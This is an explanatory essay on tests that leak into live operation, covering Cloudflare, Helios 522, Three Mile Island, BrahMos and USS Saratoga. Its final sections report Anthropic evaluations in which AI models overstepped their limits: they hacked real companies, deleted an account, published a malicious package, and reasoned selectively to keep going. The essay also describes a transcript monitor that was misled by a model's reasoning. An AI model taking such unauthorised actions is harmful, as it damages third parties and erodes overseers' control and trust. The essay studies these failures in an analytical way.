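> steps = *n*² + 7*n* + 15.

With 1,000 x's, the formula gives about a million steps for one pattern applied to one request. The amount of work depends on what visitors send, so a rule that runs quickly on short test requests may be far too slow on real ones.

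Before releasing the rule, Cloudflare tested it with a large collection of sample requests to check that the firewall blocked what it should and let the rest through. The rule passed. The tests did not check for excessive processor use, and timing them would not have exposed the fault, since the logs showed no increase in how long they took. Some weeks earlier, engineers had mistakenly removed a safeguard against runaway patterns while trying to reduce the firewall's processor use.

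Staff identified the firewall as the cause at 14:00 and decided to switch it off worldwide. They had trouble logging in because Cloudflare protected its internal tools with its own products. They switched the firewall off at 14:07, and traffic was back to normal at 14:09, 27 minutes after the release.

Cloudflare normally releases software in stages, first to its own employees, then to a few customers, then to progressively more. It exempted firewall rules because it sometimes has to block a new attack within minutes. This rule was not set to block anything, so it could not stop an attack and gained little from the exemption. Afterwards the company restored the safeguard, inspected all 3,868 of its rules, and planned staged releases for any rule that did not address an active attack.

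Graham-Cumming lists eleven things that contributed to the outage or made it worse, but omits running simulated rules on the live machines. Surfing Complexity's *Contributors, mitigators & risks* (2019), an outside analysis, adds this to the list. It belongs there because the same rule on separate machines would have exhausted those machines instead, and visitors would probably not have noticed.

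### Why discarding the output is not enough

Shadow mode runs the new logic but keeps its answers out of live execution. Running the logic uses processor time, memory and perhaps a database connection. If live requests are delayed or fail because those resources run short, the test has still changed the live output.

A moderate extra load can matter too. In the simplest model of a queue, with one processor and requests that arrive at random, the average time to answer a request is

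> *T* = *s* / (1 − *u*),

where *s* is the average time that the processor spends on a request and *u* is the share of the time that it is busy. Suppose *s* is 10 milliseconds and live work keeps the processor busy 45% of the time. The average answer takes about 18 milliseconds. Now add a shadow version that does the same amount of work on every request, at random moments of its own. The processor is busy 90% of the time and the average answer takes 100 milliseconds, more than five times as long, although the machine still has capacity to spare. If *u* reaches 1, the queue grows without limit.

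Real systems have many processors and traffic that is less random, so the numbers will differ, but in most of them delay still rises steeply near full capacity. A web page that loads a tenth of a second late is usually acceptable, but an error page isn't.

Engineers can reduce the risk while still testing on real inputs. They can send copies of live requests to separate machines, which costs more but keeps the test from using the processors that serve live visitors. They can also run the new logic on only one request in a hundred, or stop it when it reaches a strict time or memory limit. Enforcing that limit must not delay the live request. Each of these measures makes the trial less like full operation, and a sample of one in a hundred could miss the rare request that causes trouble.

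### Intention and permission

GitHub's tests were labelled as tests, and Cloudflare's rule was in simulate mode. Both labels accurately described what the engineers intended, but permissions and connections determine what a process can do. The mode setting often matches that access, so a team can work for years without finding out which of them has been protecting the live system.

An engineer can check whether permissions protect the live system by asking whether it would reject the test's commands if the mode setting were wrong or the software ignored it. If the commands would succeed, the only protection is the intention to run a test.

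One remedy is to give tests an account that can read live data but not change it. This would have prevented some of the accidents above.

| Accident | Effect of read-only access to the live system |
|---|---|
| GitHub, 2010, and Travis CI | Prevents the loss, because the live database refuses the command to erase it |
| InCommon | Helps only if the test command uses a different account from the upgrade, which may need to change the database |
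| Cambridge | Prevents the overwriting if the test uses a different account from a real restoration |
| CME | Prevents the orders, because the test system can watch the market but not trade |
| New York | No help, because a test of the counting system has to put ballots into it |
| Cloudflare | No help, because the rule was already changing no traffic |

A read-only account does not provide full isolation, because reading uses capacity. In February 2020, GitHub staff meant to run a set of queries against read replicas, which are copies of a database that handle reads to reduce the load on the main one. According to GitHub's *February service disruptions post-incident analysis* (2020), they accidentally sent the queries to the main database, and at a higher rate than intended. The load overwhelmed the software that managed connections, and other queries could no longer run reliably. A password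 that worked only on the replicas could have prevented this, but a ban on writing would not have.

Reading data can also delay other work. At the payments company GoCardless, a long-running read query and a very quick change to a database's structure together blocked every query on an important table, causing a 15-second interruption, according to danluu. Databases use locks to stop one process from altering a table while another is reading it, so a slow read can delay a change, and later queries then wait behind that change.

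Read-only access to a live database does not stop a test program from using the data to affect other systems or people. If the program reads customers' email addresses from the database and also has access to a working email service, it can send thousands of people a test invoice without changing any records. A password stored in the live data would be worse, because the program could read it and gain permissions that nobody had given it.

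People can also be wrong about whether an account is read-only. danluu describes an incident at CircleCI, another company that runs automated tests, in which an operator investigating a problem took steps they believed were read-only. Because of a gap in the permissions, the steps changed the company's firewall, which began blocking legitimate traffic. The change had bypassed the system that normally recorded such edits, so colleagues gave the firewall low priority and spent their time on other possible causes.

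The surest way to find out whether a test account can write to a live system is to try a harmless change from that account, such as adding one row to an empty table created for the purpose. If the live system accepts the row, the account has write access, even if its name suggests otherwise. A refusal is weaker evidence because it shows only that the account couldn't write to that table with the permissions it had that day. Engineers also need to repeat the attempt on each system that the test can reach.

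## Equipment and settings left in the wrong state around a test

In New York, a finished test left ballots in a database. A test on an aircraft or in a power station may leave a switch or valve in the wrong position, and the next crew may rely on it without knowing that anyone moved it. A crew may also believe at the start of a test that somebody has made the equipment safe when nobody has.

### A selector left in manual

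Early on 14 August 2005, a Boeing 737 operated by the Cypriot airline Helios landed at Larnaca. The cabin crew had heard hard bangs from a rear door during the flight. *Aircraft Accident Report Helios Airways Flight HCY522* (2006), by Greece's accident investigators (AAIASB), describes how a ground engineer inspected the door and then pressurised the parked aircraft to check the cabin for leaks.

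A selector above the pilots' heads controls the cabin pressure. On AUTO, the normal setting, a controller keeps the pressure on schedule by opening and closing a valve at the rear of the aircraft. On MAN (manual), the valve stays where it is until somebody moves it with a toggle switch. The leak check required the MAN setting. The engineer found no leak and released the aircraft for its next flight.

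Boeing's instructions for the check ended with the words "Put the Airplane Back to its Initial Condition", followed by three specific items that did not include the selector. AAIASB therefore did not count leaving the selector on MAN as a formal omission, though it thought returning it to AUTO would have been prudent.

The engineer said he had switched the selector back from manual. But the controller's memory chip, which investigators recovered from the wreckage, showed manual mode throughout the climb, with the valve stuck at about 14.6 degrees open. On several earlier flights, the controller had closed the valve to about 2 degrees soon after take-off. The selector had very probably been on manual since the leak check, because the pilots had no reason to choose that setting and never used the toggle switch they would have needed to control the valve manually.

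The pilots had several chances to notice the selector.

| Chance to notice | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| The engineer's entry in the aircraft's log | It reported the pressure test but not the change to the selector, and the engineer did not stay to brief the pilots |
| The preflight procedure, typically 40 to 80 actions that the first officer performs from memory | The selector is almost always on AUTO, so a pilot can easily look at it without seeing that it is not |
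| The checklist before engine start | One item covered both air conditioning and pressurisation, and many pilots answered "set" after checking only two altitude settings |
| The check of warning lights before taxiing | Manual mode did not trigger a warning there |
| The checklist after take-off | Pilots do it while they retract the wheels and flaps and talk to air traffic control |

A green light marked MANUAL was on the whole time, but green lights on a flight deck do not usually indicate a fault. The same two pilots did all the flight-deck checks, and each check made the next seem less necessary. AAIASB also points to the first officer's training record, which mentioned difficulties with checklists. Those difficulties may have contributed, but the captain also missed the selector.

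About five minutes after take-off, a horn warned that the air in the cabin was as thin as at 10,000 feet. The 737 used the same horn to warn of wrong take-off settings, but only on the ground. The pilots seem to have mistaken the horn for the take-off warning, since they briefly disengaged the autopilot and pulled back the throttles before continuing to climb.

The captain radioed the airline about the equipment cooling system's warning lights, which had probably come on because thin air cools poorly. The engineer who had done the leak check asked him to confirm that the pressurisation panel was on AUTO. The captain, who may already have been short of oxygen, replied by asking where the cooling system's circuit breakers were.

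The pilots' last radio transmission ended 13 minutes into the flight, and they probably lost consciousness soon afterwards. The autopilot flew the aircraft to Athens, where it circled for more than an hour. Just before the first engine ran out of fuel, a flight attendant with a commercial pilot's licence reached the controls but could not save the aircraft. All 121 people on board died.

Without the leak check, the selector would have stayed on AUTO and the cabin would have pressurised normally. So by the equation, the test leaked into live operation, although it ended hours before the flight. The case also fits Rushby's rule, since the engineer could change the selector and the aircraft's pressure system depended on it.

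Boeing added the missing step to its instructions within seven weeks, but the problem with the horn took much longer to address. Irish investigators had recommended a separate visual warning after earlier pressurisation incidents, and Boeing had replied in 2003 that it had no plans to offer one. The US regulator, the FAA, ordered separate warning lights for older 737s in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Model 737-100, -200, -200C, -300, -400* (2011) and extended the order to newer models in *Airworthiness Directives; the Boeing Company* (2013). The first order covered 741 aircraft, according to FlightGlobal, and the regulator had found 25 cases of crews misreading the horn. The lights help a crew understand the emergency, but they come on only once the cabin pressure is too low.

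### Closed valves at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear station in Pennsylvania. Emergency pumps started automatically, but a closed valve on each of the two emergency lines blocked the water. The plant's licence did not allow it to run with both valves closed.

An operator noticed that the emergency pumps were running but missed two lights showing that the valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one of the lights, and nobody knows why he missed the other. Eight minutes passed before the operators opened the valves.

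Staff had closed both valves two days earlier for a routine test of the emergency pumps. The President's Commission that investigated the accident could not establish whether staff reopened them afterward. If they did, an operator may have closed the valves by mistake in the first moments of the accident, or somebody may have closed them from another part of the plant. The commission also found that staff did not systematically check the valves at shift changes, so if the valves had been closed since the test, several shifts could have passed without anyone noticing.

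The commission concluded that the closed valves, which blocked emergency feedwater for eight minutes, had no significant effect on the outcome of the accident. A relief valve on the reactor's own cooling system did far more damage. It stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes and drained water the core needed.

The commission did say that the closed valves added to the operators' confusion, but how much this mattered is harder to judge. During the same eight minutes, the operators made a much worse error by cutting back the emergency water flowing into the reactor, mainly because a misleading gauge reading made them think the cooling system was too full. The closed valves probably had little to do with that error, but they gave the operators another problem to solve at a critical time.

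Closing both valves for one test also meant that the second line could no longer back up the first. If staff test one line at a time and confirm that the first is open before starting on the second, forgetting a single step leaves at most one line closed.

### A missile still connected during an inspection

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. It flew about 200 km from Sirsa and fell near Mian Channu without killing anyone, according to Janes' *Technical fault causes Indian missile to crash in Pakistan*. The Indian government later told a court that the accident could have led to a warlike situation, according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*.

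Two days after India's 2022 launch of a BrahMos missile into Pakistan, the defence ministry attributed it to a technical malfunction during routine maintenance (DW, *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan*, 2022). That August, the air force instead blamed officers who had departed from standard procedures, and the government dismissed three of them (Kadidal, *India fires three officers for accidental BrahMos launch*, 2022).

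One of the three, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, challenged his dismissal in the Delhi High Court, and the air force had to explain the launch in more detail in a court filing. Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan* reports that the air force's inquiry examined 16 witnesses. A convoy with a mobile launcher was due to move as part of an inspection. According to the filing, quoted in The Defence Space's *IAF reveals reasons behind accidental BrahMos combat missile firing into Pakistan*, the convoy's commander did not make sure that the crew had disconnected the combat connectors of all the missiles on board. The connectors "remained connected to the junction box", which the air force said led to the launch.

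The filing is one side's case in a lawsuit, and Sharma says the air force has blamed him unfairly. An attached connector lets a launch command reach the missile but does not issue one, so it cannot explain the launch by itself. Kazmi, writing for a Pakistani think tank, quotes a finding that the combat crew knew about the connectors and failed to stop the launcher's commander from "committing an unsafe act of launching". If the finding is accurate, the launch required both an attached connector and someone acting at the controls.

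Equipment was in the wrong state after a test at Helios and before an inspection in India, where the missiles were still ready for combat.

### Why unplugging is safer than a rule

A rule against launching during an inspection works only if everyone follows it every time. With the connector off, a launch command should not reach the missile, even if the sender is careless, confused about the mode or convinced that there is a war on. The crew has to disconnect it only once, and a supervisor can check the plug before the inspection begins, but has no comparable way to check in advance that nobody will break a rule.

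But disconnecting the missile is itself a step that somebody has to remember. Let *q* be the chance that a crew leaves the connector attached, and *c* the chance that somebody then sends a launch command during the inspection. The chance of an accidental launch is

> *q* × *c*.

If *q* is 1 in 100 and *c* is 1 in 10,000 (both figures are invented), an accident happens once in a million inspections, compared with once in 10,000 without the rule about connectors. But *c* may rise, because a crew that trusts the disconnection may start to practise the whole launch sequence, which now seems harmless. If they practise it at every inspection, *c* is 1 and the risk is 1 in 100. That is a hundred times the risk with a crew that has no disconnection and is careful for that reason.

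It would be safer to keep the connectors off the missiles and attach them only for combat. If a crew then forgot a step, the missile would not fire. But attaching the connectors would slow a launch, and a mobile launcher may have to fire at short notice. The precaution can also fail if somebody attaches the connectors for the wrong reason, as a sailor did in Taiwan before the 2016 launch.

### Putting the system back

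Software can restore many settings without relying on anyone's memory. A test program can record each setting before changing it and put it back at the end, using a block of code that runs even if the test fails halfway. That block won't run if the machine loses power, so it is safer for the live system to put a time limit on the change. A company that monitors fire alarms could have its system resume monitoring after an hour unless the building manager asks for longer. If everyone forgets, the worst result is a needless visit from the fire brigade.

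An instruction to restore the "initial condition" could mean the state before the test or the correct state for live operation, and these differ if something was already wrong. If the selector at Larnaca had been on MAN when the engineer arrived, returning it to its pre-test position would have left it on MAN. A list that names the required position of every switch avoids this problem.

Automatic restoration would not suit every control. Pilots need manual pressurisation when the automatic system fails, and a selector that returned to AUTO by itself could put a faulty controller back in control of cabin pressure. A better safeguard would be an alarm that sounds at take-off if the selector is not on AUTO.

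A second person can check the result, preferably by working through that list without having watched the first person do the job. But checking what the system does is often more reliable than checking the positions of its switches. After an earlier 737 incident, Irish investigators recommended that crews check the pressurisation as they pass 10,000 feet, and the airline concerned agreed. On Flight 522, that check would have shown the cabin altitude rising almost as fast as the aircraft's, whichever switch was wrongly set. However, this kind of check finds the fault only in live operation, when there may be little time to deal with it, and it can't be used on a missile's connectors, because the check would involve launching the missile.

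### What the lights should show

At Three Mile Island, a light on the control panel went off when the electric power that opened the relief valve was cut. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but the light showed only the command sent to the valve. A sensor on the valve, or one that detected flow in the pipe beyond it, could have shown that the valve was still open.

The lights for the emergency feedwater valves and the Helios selector showed the actual positions, but people still missed them. An accurate light is easy to ignore if it looks normal. AAIASB asked Boeing to make manual mode more conspicuous and suggested a different colour. Boeing objected that this could make pilots think something else had failed. The objection has some merit, because pilots who had chosen manual mode on purpose would then have to fly with a misleading warning in view.

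Adding alarms for every unusual position would not solve the problem either. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit, so one more would hardly have stood out. An alarm is more useful if it depends on what the plant is doing. A closed feedwater valve may be normal during a test but not when the emergency pump is running on a real demand, so the alarm could sound when the valve is closed and the pump is running. A test of the pump could also set it off, so staff might switch the alarm off for the test and then have to remember to switch it back on.

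## People and AI models who mistake live for test

Labels, switches and plugs do little to restrain someone who is wrong about whether a test is under way. People may take an exercise for a real attack and use real weapons, or take a real emergency for an exercise and do nothing. In 2026, AI models under evaluation at Anthropic broke into real computers that they described as simulated or as part of the exercise.

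### A drill that sounded like a battle

Shortly after midnight on 2 October 1992, during a NATO exercise, the American aircraft carrier USS Saratoga fired two live missiles at the Turkish destroyer Muavenet. They hit the bridge, killing five people, including the captain, and seriously injuring 13. The US Naval Safety Command gives a minute-by-minute account based on the Navy's court of inquiry.

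At about 8:30 the previous evening, the officer in charge of the carrier's combat centre had set up a simulated attack on three ships that were playing the enemy. He did not make sure that everyone involved knew it was simulated. About three hours later, a supervisor woke two missile operators who were sleeping beside their equipment near the stern. One of them thought at first it was an exercise because of what the supervisor said. But they had never had an unplanned missile drill in the middle of the night, and a lieutenant who phoned to give them targets sounded so urgent that they decided the threat was real.

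During the firing sequence, they could talk to only one person in the combat centre, the target operator. He had also just woken up, and nobody had briefed him. At 11:53 he asked for permission to "arm and tune" the missiles. All three sailors had learned that this order came only before real firing. The two officers who handled the request did not know this and gave permission.

One of the missile operators then asked, "Is this the real thing?" The target operator said yes, without checking with the officers in the same room. Ten minutes later the missiles were in the air, and an officer was protesting that it was an exercise.

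The launcher could not fire until a sailor set its safety switches and plugs by hand, and he did so deliberately. The jets he heard taking off from the deck seemed to confirm that the attack was real. In Taiwan, unplugging the live missiles would have protected against a sailor who thought he was practising. It protects much less against someone who believes the emergency is real, as the officer in Hawaii probably did, because that person will plug the missile back in.

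### Asking whether a hijacking was real

On 11 September 2001, air defence staff in the north-eastern United States had to check whether a reported hijacking was real or part of an exercise. At 8:37 a.m., Boston's air traffic control centre phoned their headquarters, which was part of NORAD, to report that a hijacked aircraft was heading for New York and to ask for fighters. According to the 9/11 Commission, the first reply was "Is this real-world or exercise?" The caller said it was not an exercise or a test, and the staff ordered two fighters to battle stations.

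On the morning of September 11, 2001, NORAD staff had good reason to ask whether the reported hijacking was part of an exercise. An exercise called Vigilant Guardian had been running for days, and they were expecting more of it that morning. *9-11*, a series of blog posts by a former member of the 9/11 Commission's staff, concludes that the exercise did not interfere with the response. It came closest to interfering at about 9:30, when simulated radar data began to reach staff who were searching for a hijacked aircraft. Recordings quoted in the *9-11* post on the exercise show that the officer in charge ordered the simulation off, and that staff passed on the order within ten seconds.

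Asking whether the hijacking was real or an exercise took a few seconds of the nine minutes between the call and the first crash. A sailor on the Saratoga asked almost the same question and got the wrong answer. Asking helps only if the person who answers has another way of knowing. Controllers in Boston had heard the hijackers over the radio, but the Saratoga's target operator knew no more than the sailor who asked.

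### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

AI companies use capture-the-flag exercises to measure how well a model can break into computers. The model receives a fictional scenario and a target machine, and has to find a piece of secret text called the flag. Anthropic told its models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. In its July 2026 report, Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, the company whose test environment it was using. Anthropic had also set no limits in the prompt on where the models could look for the flag.

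Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which it thought a model could have obtained internet access, and by the next day it had found three incidents. The two affected organisations that it managed to reach that month had not noticed anything.

The first search missed some runs. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found more runs with internet access, including a fourth incident, which dated from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. In a reassessment published in September, Anthropic said the wider search had found the same four incidents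 and no others as serious.

| Model | How it came to a real target | What it wrote about the target | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its own target unreachable and looked elsewhere | Part of the exercise | It used up its allowance of text |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company had almost the same name as the fictional one | Real, but part of the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
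| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a harmful software package for its fictional target to install | Simulated | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours and it searched nearby addresses | Simulated, and later real | It stopped attacking |

Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four runs. It obtained several hundred rows of live data, and in one run it deleted a user's account. Anthropic considered this the most serious impact of the three incidents it reported in July.

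Mythos 5 put its package on PyPI, the public store from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen real systems ran it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them. One firm's scanner exposed its login details in the process, and the model used them to enter the firm's live database. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour. Hakan (2026) reports in *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter, that an outsider also identified the package, so this part of the account does not depend entirely on Anthropic's records.

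When the early Opus 4.6 realised that it had broken its target, it tried to abandon the task. Anthropic had provided a command for this, but another misconfiguration stopped it from working. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a stranger's machine and read one person's private information.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a Meta model hacked a real company during a safety test. It is unclear whether the model mistook the company for a simulated target. If it did not, the case had much the same result as Anthropic's but a different cause.

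### Two explanations from the same company

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment (a fault in what a model is disposed to do). The models had false information about their environment, and Anthropic thought they were arguably reasonable to mistake real systems for simulated ones. It was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three it then knew about, had stopped once it recognised a real company.

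In September Anthropic still thought that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but by then it had also found two faults in the models themselves: biased reasoning, which meant interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, which meant continuing the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic also said it should not have used what the models wrote to make such strong claims about what they believed.

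The two explanations are compatible up to a point. The open connection explains how the models could reach real companies, and biased reasoning may explain why they continued for hours after the evidence indicated that their targets were real. But the explanations lead to different expectations. If false information was the only problem, a model should behave well once it has good evidence that its target is real.

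### What Mythos 5 made of the evidence

Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. It showed separate copies of the model the tool outputs from the run, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. These copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only three cases, or 1% of actions. It described the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% of actions and did not say whether it was real in the other 27%.

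(Three is 1% of about 300, and the run had nearly 1,900 actions, so the percentages probably cover only some of them.)

Part of the gap arises because Anthropic asked the separate copies directly whether each output was real, but nobody asked the model during its run. This difference can't explain much of the gap, because even when the model did judge whether the evidence was real, it called it real only about once in 70 times.

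The separate copies also judged the outputs without the context of the original task, in which Anthropic had said there was no internet access. Anyone who trusts that statement should need more evidence to conclude that the internet is real. Suppose a model starts by giving this a chance of one in 1,000, and that each clue is twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. After *n* independent clues, the odds that the internet is real are

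> 2ⁿ to 999.

After ten clues, the odds that execution is live are about even, and after 20 they are roughly 1,000 to one in favour. So trust in the prompt could explain why Mythos 5 dismissed the first few clues, but it hardly explains why the model was still dismissing them more than a thousand actions later.

The calculation fails if the clues are not independent. A perfect copy of the internet would produce the same clues as the real one, so no number of clues could count against it. Mythos 5 in effect fell back on this theory when it called its surroundings a "very elaborate simulated-internet environment". But a theory that fits every possible observation gets no support from any of them, and it is hard to see why anyone would build a copy of the internet for one hacking exercise.

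The timing of Mythos 5's doubts is more damaging, because they were strongest around when it decided to publish the package and faded as it went on. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing, as many as 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might, but almost none did by the time it published.

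It also acknowledged possible harm more often, in 27% of answers instead of the usual 13%, when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. Anthropic regards the effect as fairly small.

Researchers also used tools that turn a model's internal activity into words. For 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, the tools' output contained a signal that the environment was real. The tools can produce false output, and Anthropic does not treat the result as conclusive. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

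### Changing the evidence

If the models attacked because they thought their targets were simulated, evidence that the targets were real should have stopped them. Anthropic tested this by editing the transcripts at important moments, letting the same model continue from there, and using another model to classify what it did.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Clues that the internet is real | It said that its target might be real far more often (88%, up from about 11%), but carried on just as often (about 45%) |
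| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the target is on the public internet | It never published the package by the original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder to stay within the task, just before its next action | It stopped in 90% of runs |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | It stopped in 40% of runs |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | It acted against the company in 67% of runs, compared with 69% without the record |
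| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | It acted in 23% of runs, nearly always just to read |
| Opus 4.7 | A note in the user's message prohibiting access | It did not act in any run |
| Research model | A fictional name in place of the real company's | It never backed off, compared with 5.5% of runs with the real name |
| Research model | A sentence in its own reasoning that the company is real | It always backed off |

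Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so more evidence of this made no difference. It assumed it had permission because it could reach the company from the exercise. It said yes 75% of the time when Anthropic asked whether it had authorisation, but conceded every time that it had none when asked who had authorised it. The July explanation fits this case fairly well if "false belief" includes a false belief about permission, although the model could apparently have corrected that belief by asking itself who had authorised it.

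The July explanation does not fit Mythos 5 well. Clues changed what the model said about its target but not what it did. Only an unambiguous statement stopped it from publishing, and even then it sometimes looked for another way to publish that it could regard as simulated.

The research model's decision to stop now looks less reassuring than it did in July. When Anthropic replayed that moment and let the model take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of runs. If each further ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have had about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. But the chances may not have been independent, in which case a model that carried on once might have carried on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

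Letting the model end the task made much more difference. When Anthropic added an instruction that it could stop without penalty if the environment had failed, the model always stopped within four turns of finding that its target was gone. The early Opus 4.6 had looked for a way to end the task eight times. Some of the harm may have occurred because the model had no way to complete the exercise or end it.

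These experiments all start in the middle of a transcript, so the model inherits a long record of its own earlier behaviour and may continue partly because it has already begun. This makes it hard to tell how the models would behave from a fresh start. Anthropic thinks this tendency to continue is a real part of the fault, and the fact that the reminder's effect faded quickly supports that view.

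### Running the scenario again

To avoid this problem, Anthropic had an automated auditor build exercises from scratch. A model could solve each one only by going outside the stated limits, onto a realistic but simulated internet. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into a third party's system or deceiving a person. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so in 82%, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

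Anthropic presents this as an improvement, and it is a large one compared with Mythos 5. It is less clear that models are improving in general, because the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did severe harm in 21% and 22% of runs, less often than either newer model. Anthropic warns against giving much weight to the exact ranking, because the results depend on details of the auditor. The auditor was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in an ordinary test.

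A more basic difficulty with the replication is that every model that did severe harm had first expressed the correct belief that something was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of the harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. A replication that harms nobody has to be a simulation, so a model that detects this hasn't made the mistake that the replication was meant to study.

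A lower rate of harm may mean that newer models are more careful or that they are less likely to conclude they are in a simulation. Anthropic found signs of both. The newer models reached that conclusion less often and did less harm when they reached it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports a similar dispute over a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, which disagrees with Anthropic about whether newer models behaved better because of training or because they knew they were being tested.

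### A belief that spreads to the monitor

Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents. One of its monitors is a model that reads transcripts afterwards and flags dangerous behaviour. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, commands and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

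The target operator on the Saratoga passed on a false belief in much the same way. The missile operators had no other source of information, so they acted on his mistake. Even a perfectly competent second observer is not independent after reading the first one's explanation.

Withholding a model's reasoning from the monitor also has a drawback. The same monitor caught the research model only because that model had noticed the harm and written about it; the model's commands and their results were not enough on their own. A monitor that never read the reasoning would have done better on Mythos 5 but worse on the research model, so running both kinds would be safer.

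This also casts some doubt on the search of 481 million transcripts, because a Claude model reviewed the suspicious ones. But the search did find the Mythos 5 incident again, so it was less easily misled than the monitor.

### Learning that nothing is real

Models like Mythos 5 learn partly by trial and error on many practice tasks, most of which cannot affect the outside world. Anthropic suggests this may incline them to conclude they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that a website or application was not real. In one case, it paid with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox "anyway".

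The model was right that it was in a sandbox, so the habit did no harm at the time. The habit carries the same risk as running drills on a live console, where the same clicks are harmless on most days but not all. However, it is not an established cause of the biased reasoning. Anthropic found no single origin for that reasoning, which became rarer as Mythos 5's training went on.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with extra tasks that rewarded the model for accepting a legitimate obstacle and giving up. Staff found the version without those tasks much more usable, and Anthropic released that one. It now thinks leaving the tasks out was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour. In a later experiment, training with a broader set of such tasks lowered the average score for biased reasoning from about 4.1 to 2.8, on a scale where 1 is best.

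### Outside scrutiny

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which made the models. Anthropic chose the experiments and relied heavily on AI models to classify the results because there were too many for people to check. It examined the fourth incident in much less depth than the others. But it published the Mythos 5 transcript in the September reassessment, so outsiders can repeat at least part of the analysis.

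Commentators have put more of the blame on the tests than Anthropic does. The Next Web treats the incidents as a problem in the evaluation supply chain, since the same partner built all four exercises. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the conditions the four cases shared were design decisions, and the September text does not name Irregular, whereas the July report did. The point about design is fair for the missing limits in the prompt, but neither company meant to leave the connection open. A shared supplier also can't explain why Mythos 5 continued despite evidence that led other models to stop.

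METR agreed to investigate all four incidents independently, with access to Anthropic's staff and a wide range of transcripts. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended. No report from the investigation seems to have appeared by early December 2026. METR did publish two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report that autumn, but neither is a substitute for an independent investigation of the incidents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the risk report. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) used much more internal information, but about whether AI is speeding up AI research.

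### Does a false belief excuse the act?

A natural defence of the models is that they thought their acts were simulated, so the acts were not wrong. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The model believed that it was acting only on a simulation.
2. This belief was reasonable.
3. If the belief had been true, the act would have been acceptable.
4. An act is not wrong if it would have been acceptable in the situation that the actor reasonably believed to exist.

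The first premise is false for half of the models. Opus 4.7 knew that it was attacking a real company, and the early Opus 4.6 never described its environment as simulated. The only excuse for either would be that it thought it had permission. Judging by its reasoning and answers, the research model probably did believe that its environment was simulated for most of its run.

Mythos 5 professed the belief but was not certain of it. At one point Anthropic asked for the probability that its target was real, and it answered 5%. When Anthropic asked why it was going ahead in that case, it lowered the figure to 1–2% or less. Even a small probability can matter. Let *p* be the chance that the target is real, *H* the harm if it is, and *B* the benefit of carrying on. On a simple weighing of costs and benefits, the act is justified only if

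> *B* > *p* × *H*.

If there is a 5% chance that the target is real, carrying on is wrong when the possible harm is more than 20 times the benefit. The benefit here was finding a piece of text in an exercise, and the possible harm was a break-in at a real company. At 1%, the threshold is 100 times the benefit, which the harm from a break-in probably still exceeds.

Whether the belief was reasonable depends on what the person or model could have found out. The Navy's court of inquiry did not fault the sailor who fired the Saratoga's missiles. He had no independent way to tell friend from enemy, and his colleague in the mount had asked whether it was real. The target operator had less excuse, because he could have asked an officer in the room the same question.

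By that standard, the research model has a fair excuse, because it spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, although it judged the results with some bias. Mythos 5 never tested this systematically after reaching the real internet, even though it had hours to do so, while the Saratoga's crew had minutes. But the people both models were working for had told them something false, and the run included no human they could have asked. Such exercises also commonly use realistic targets. These points excuse the models' early mistakes much better than their later persistence.

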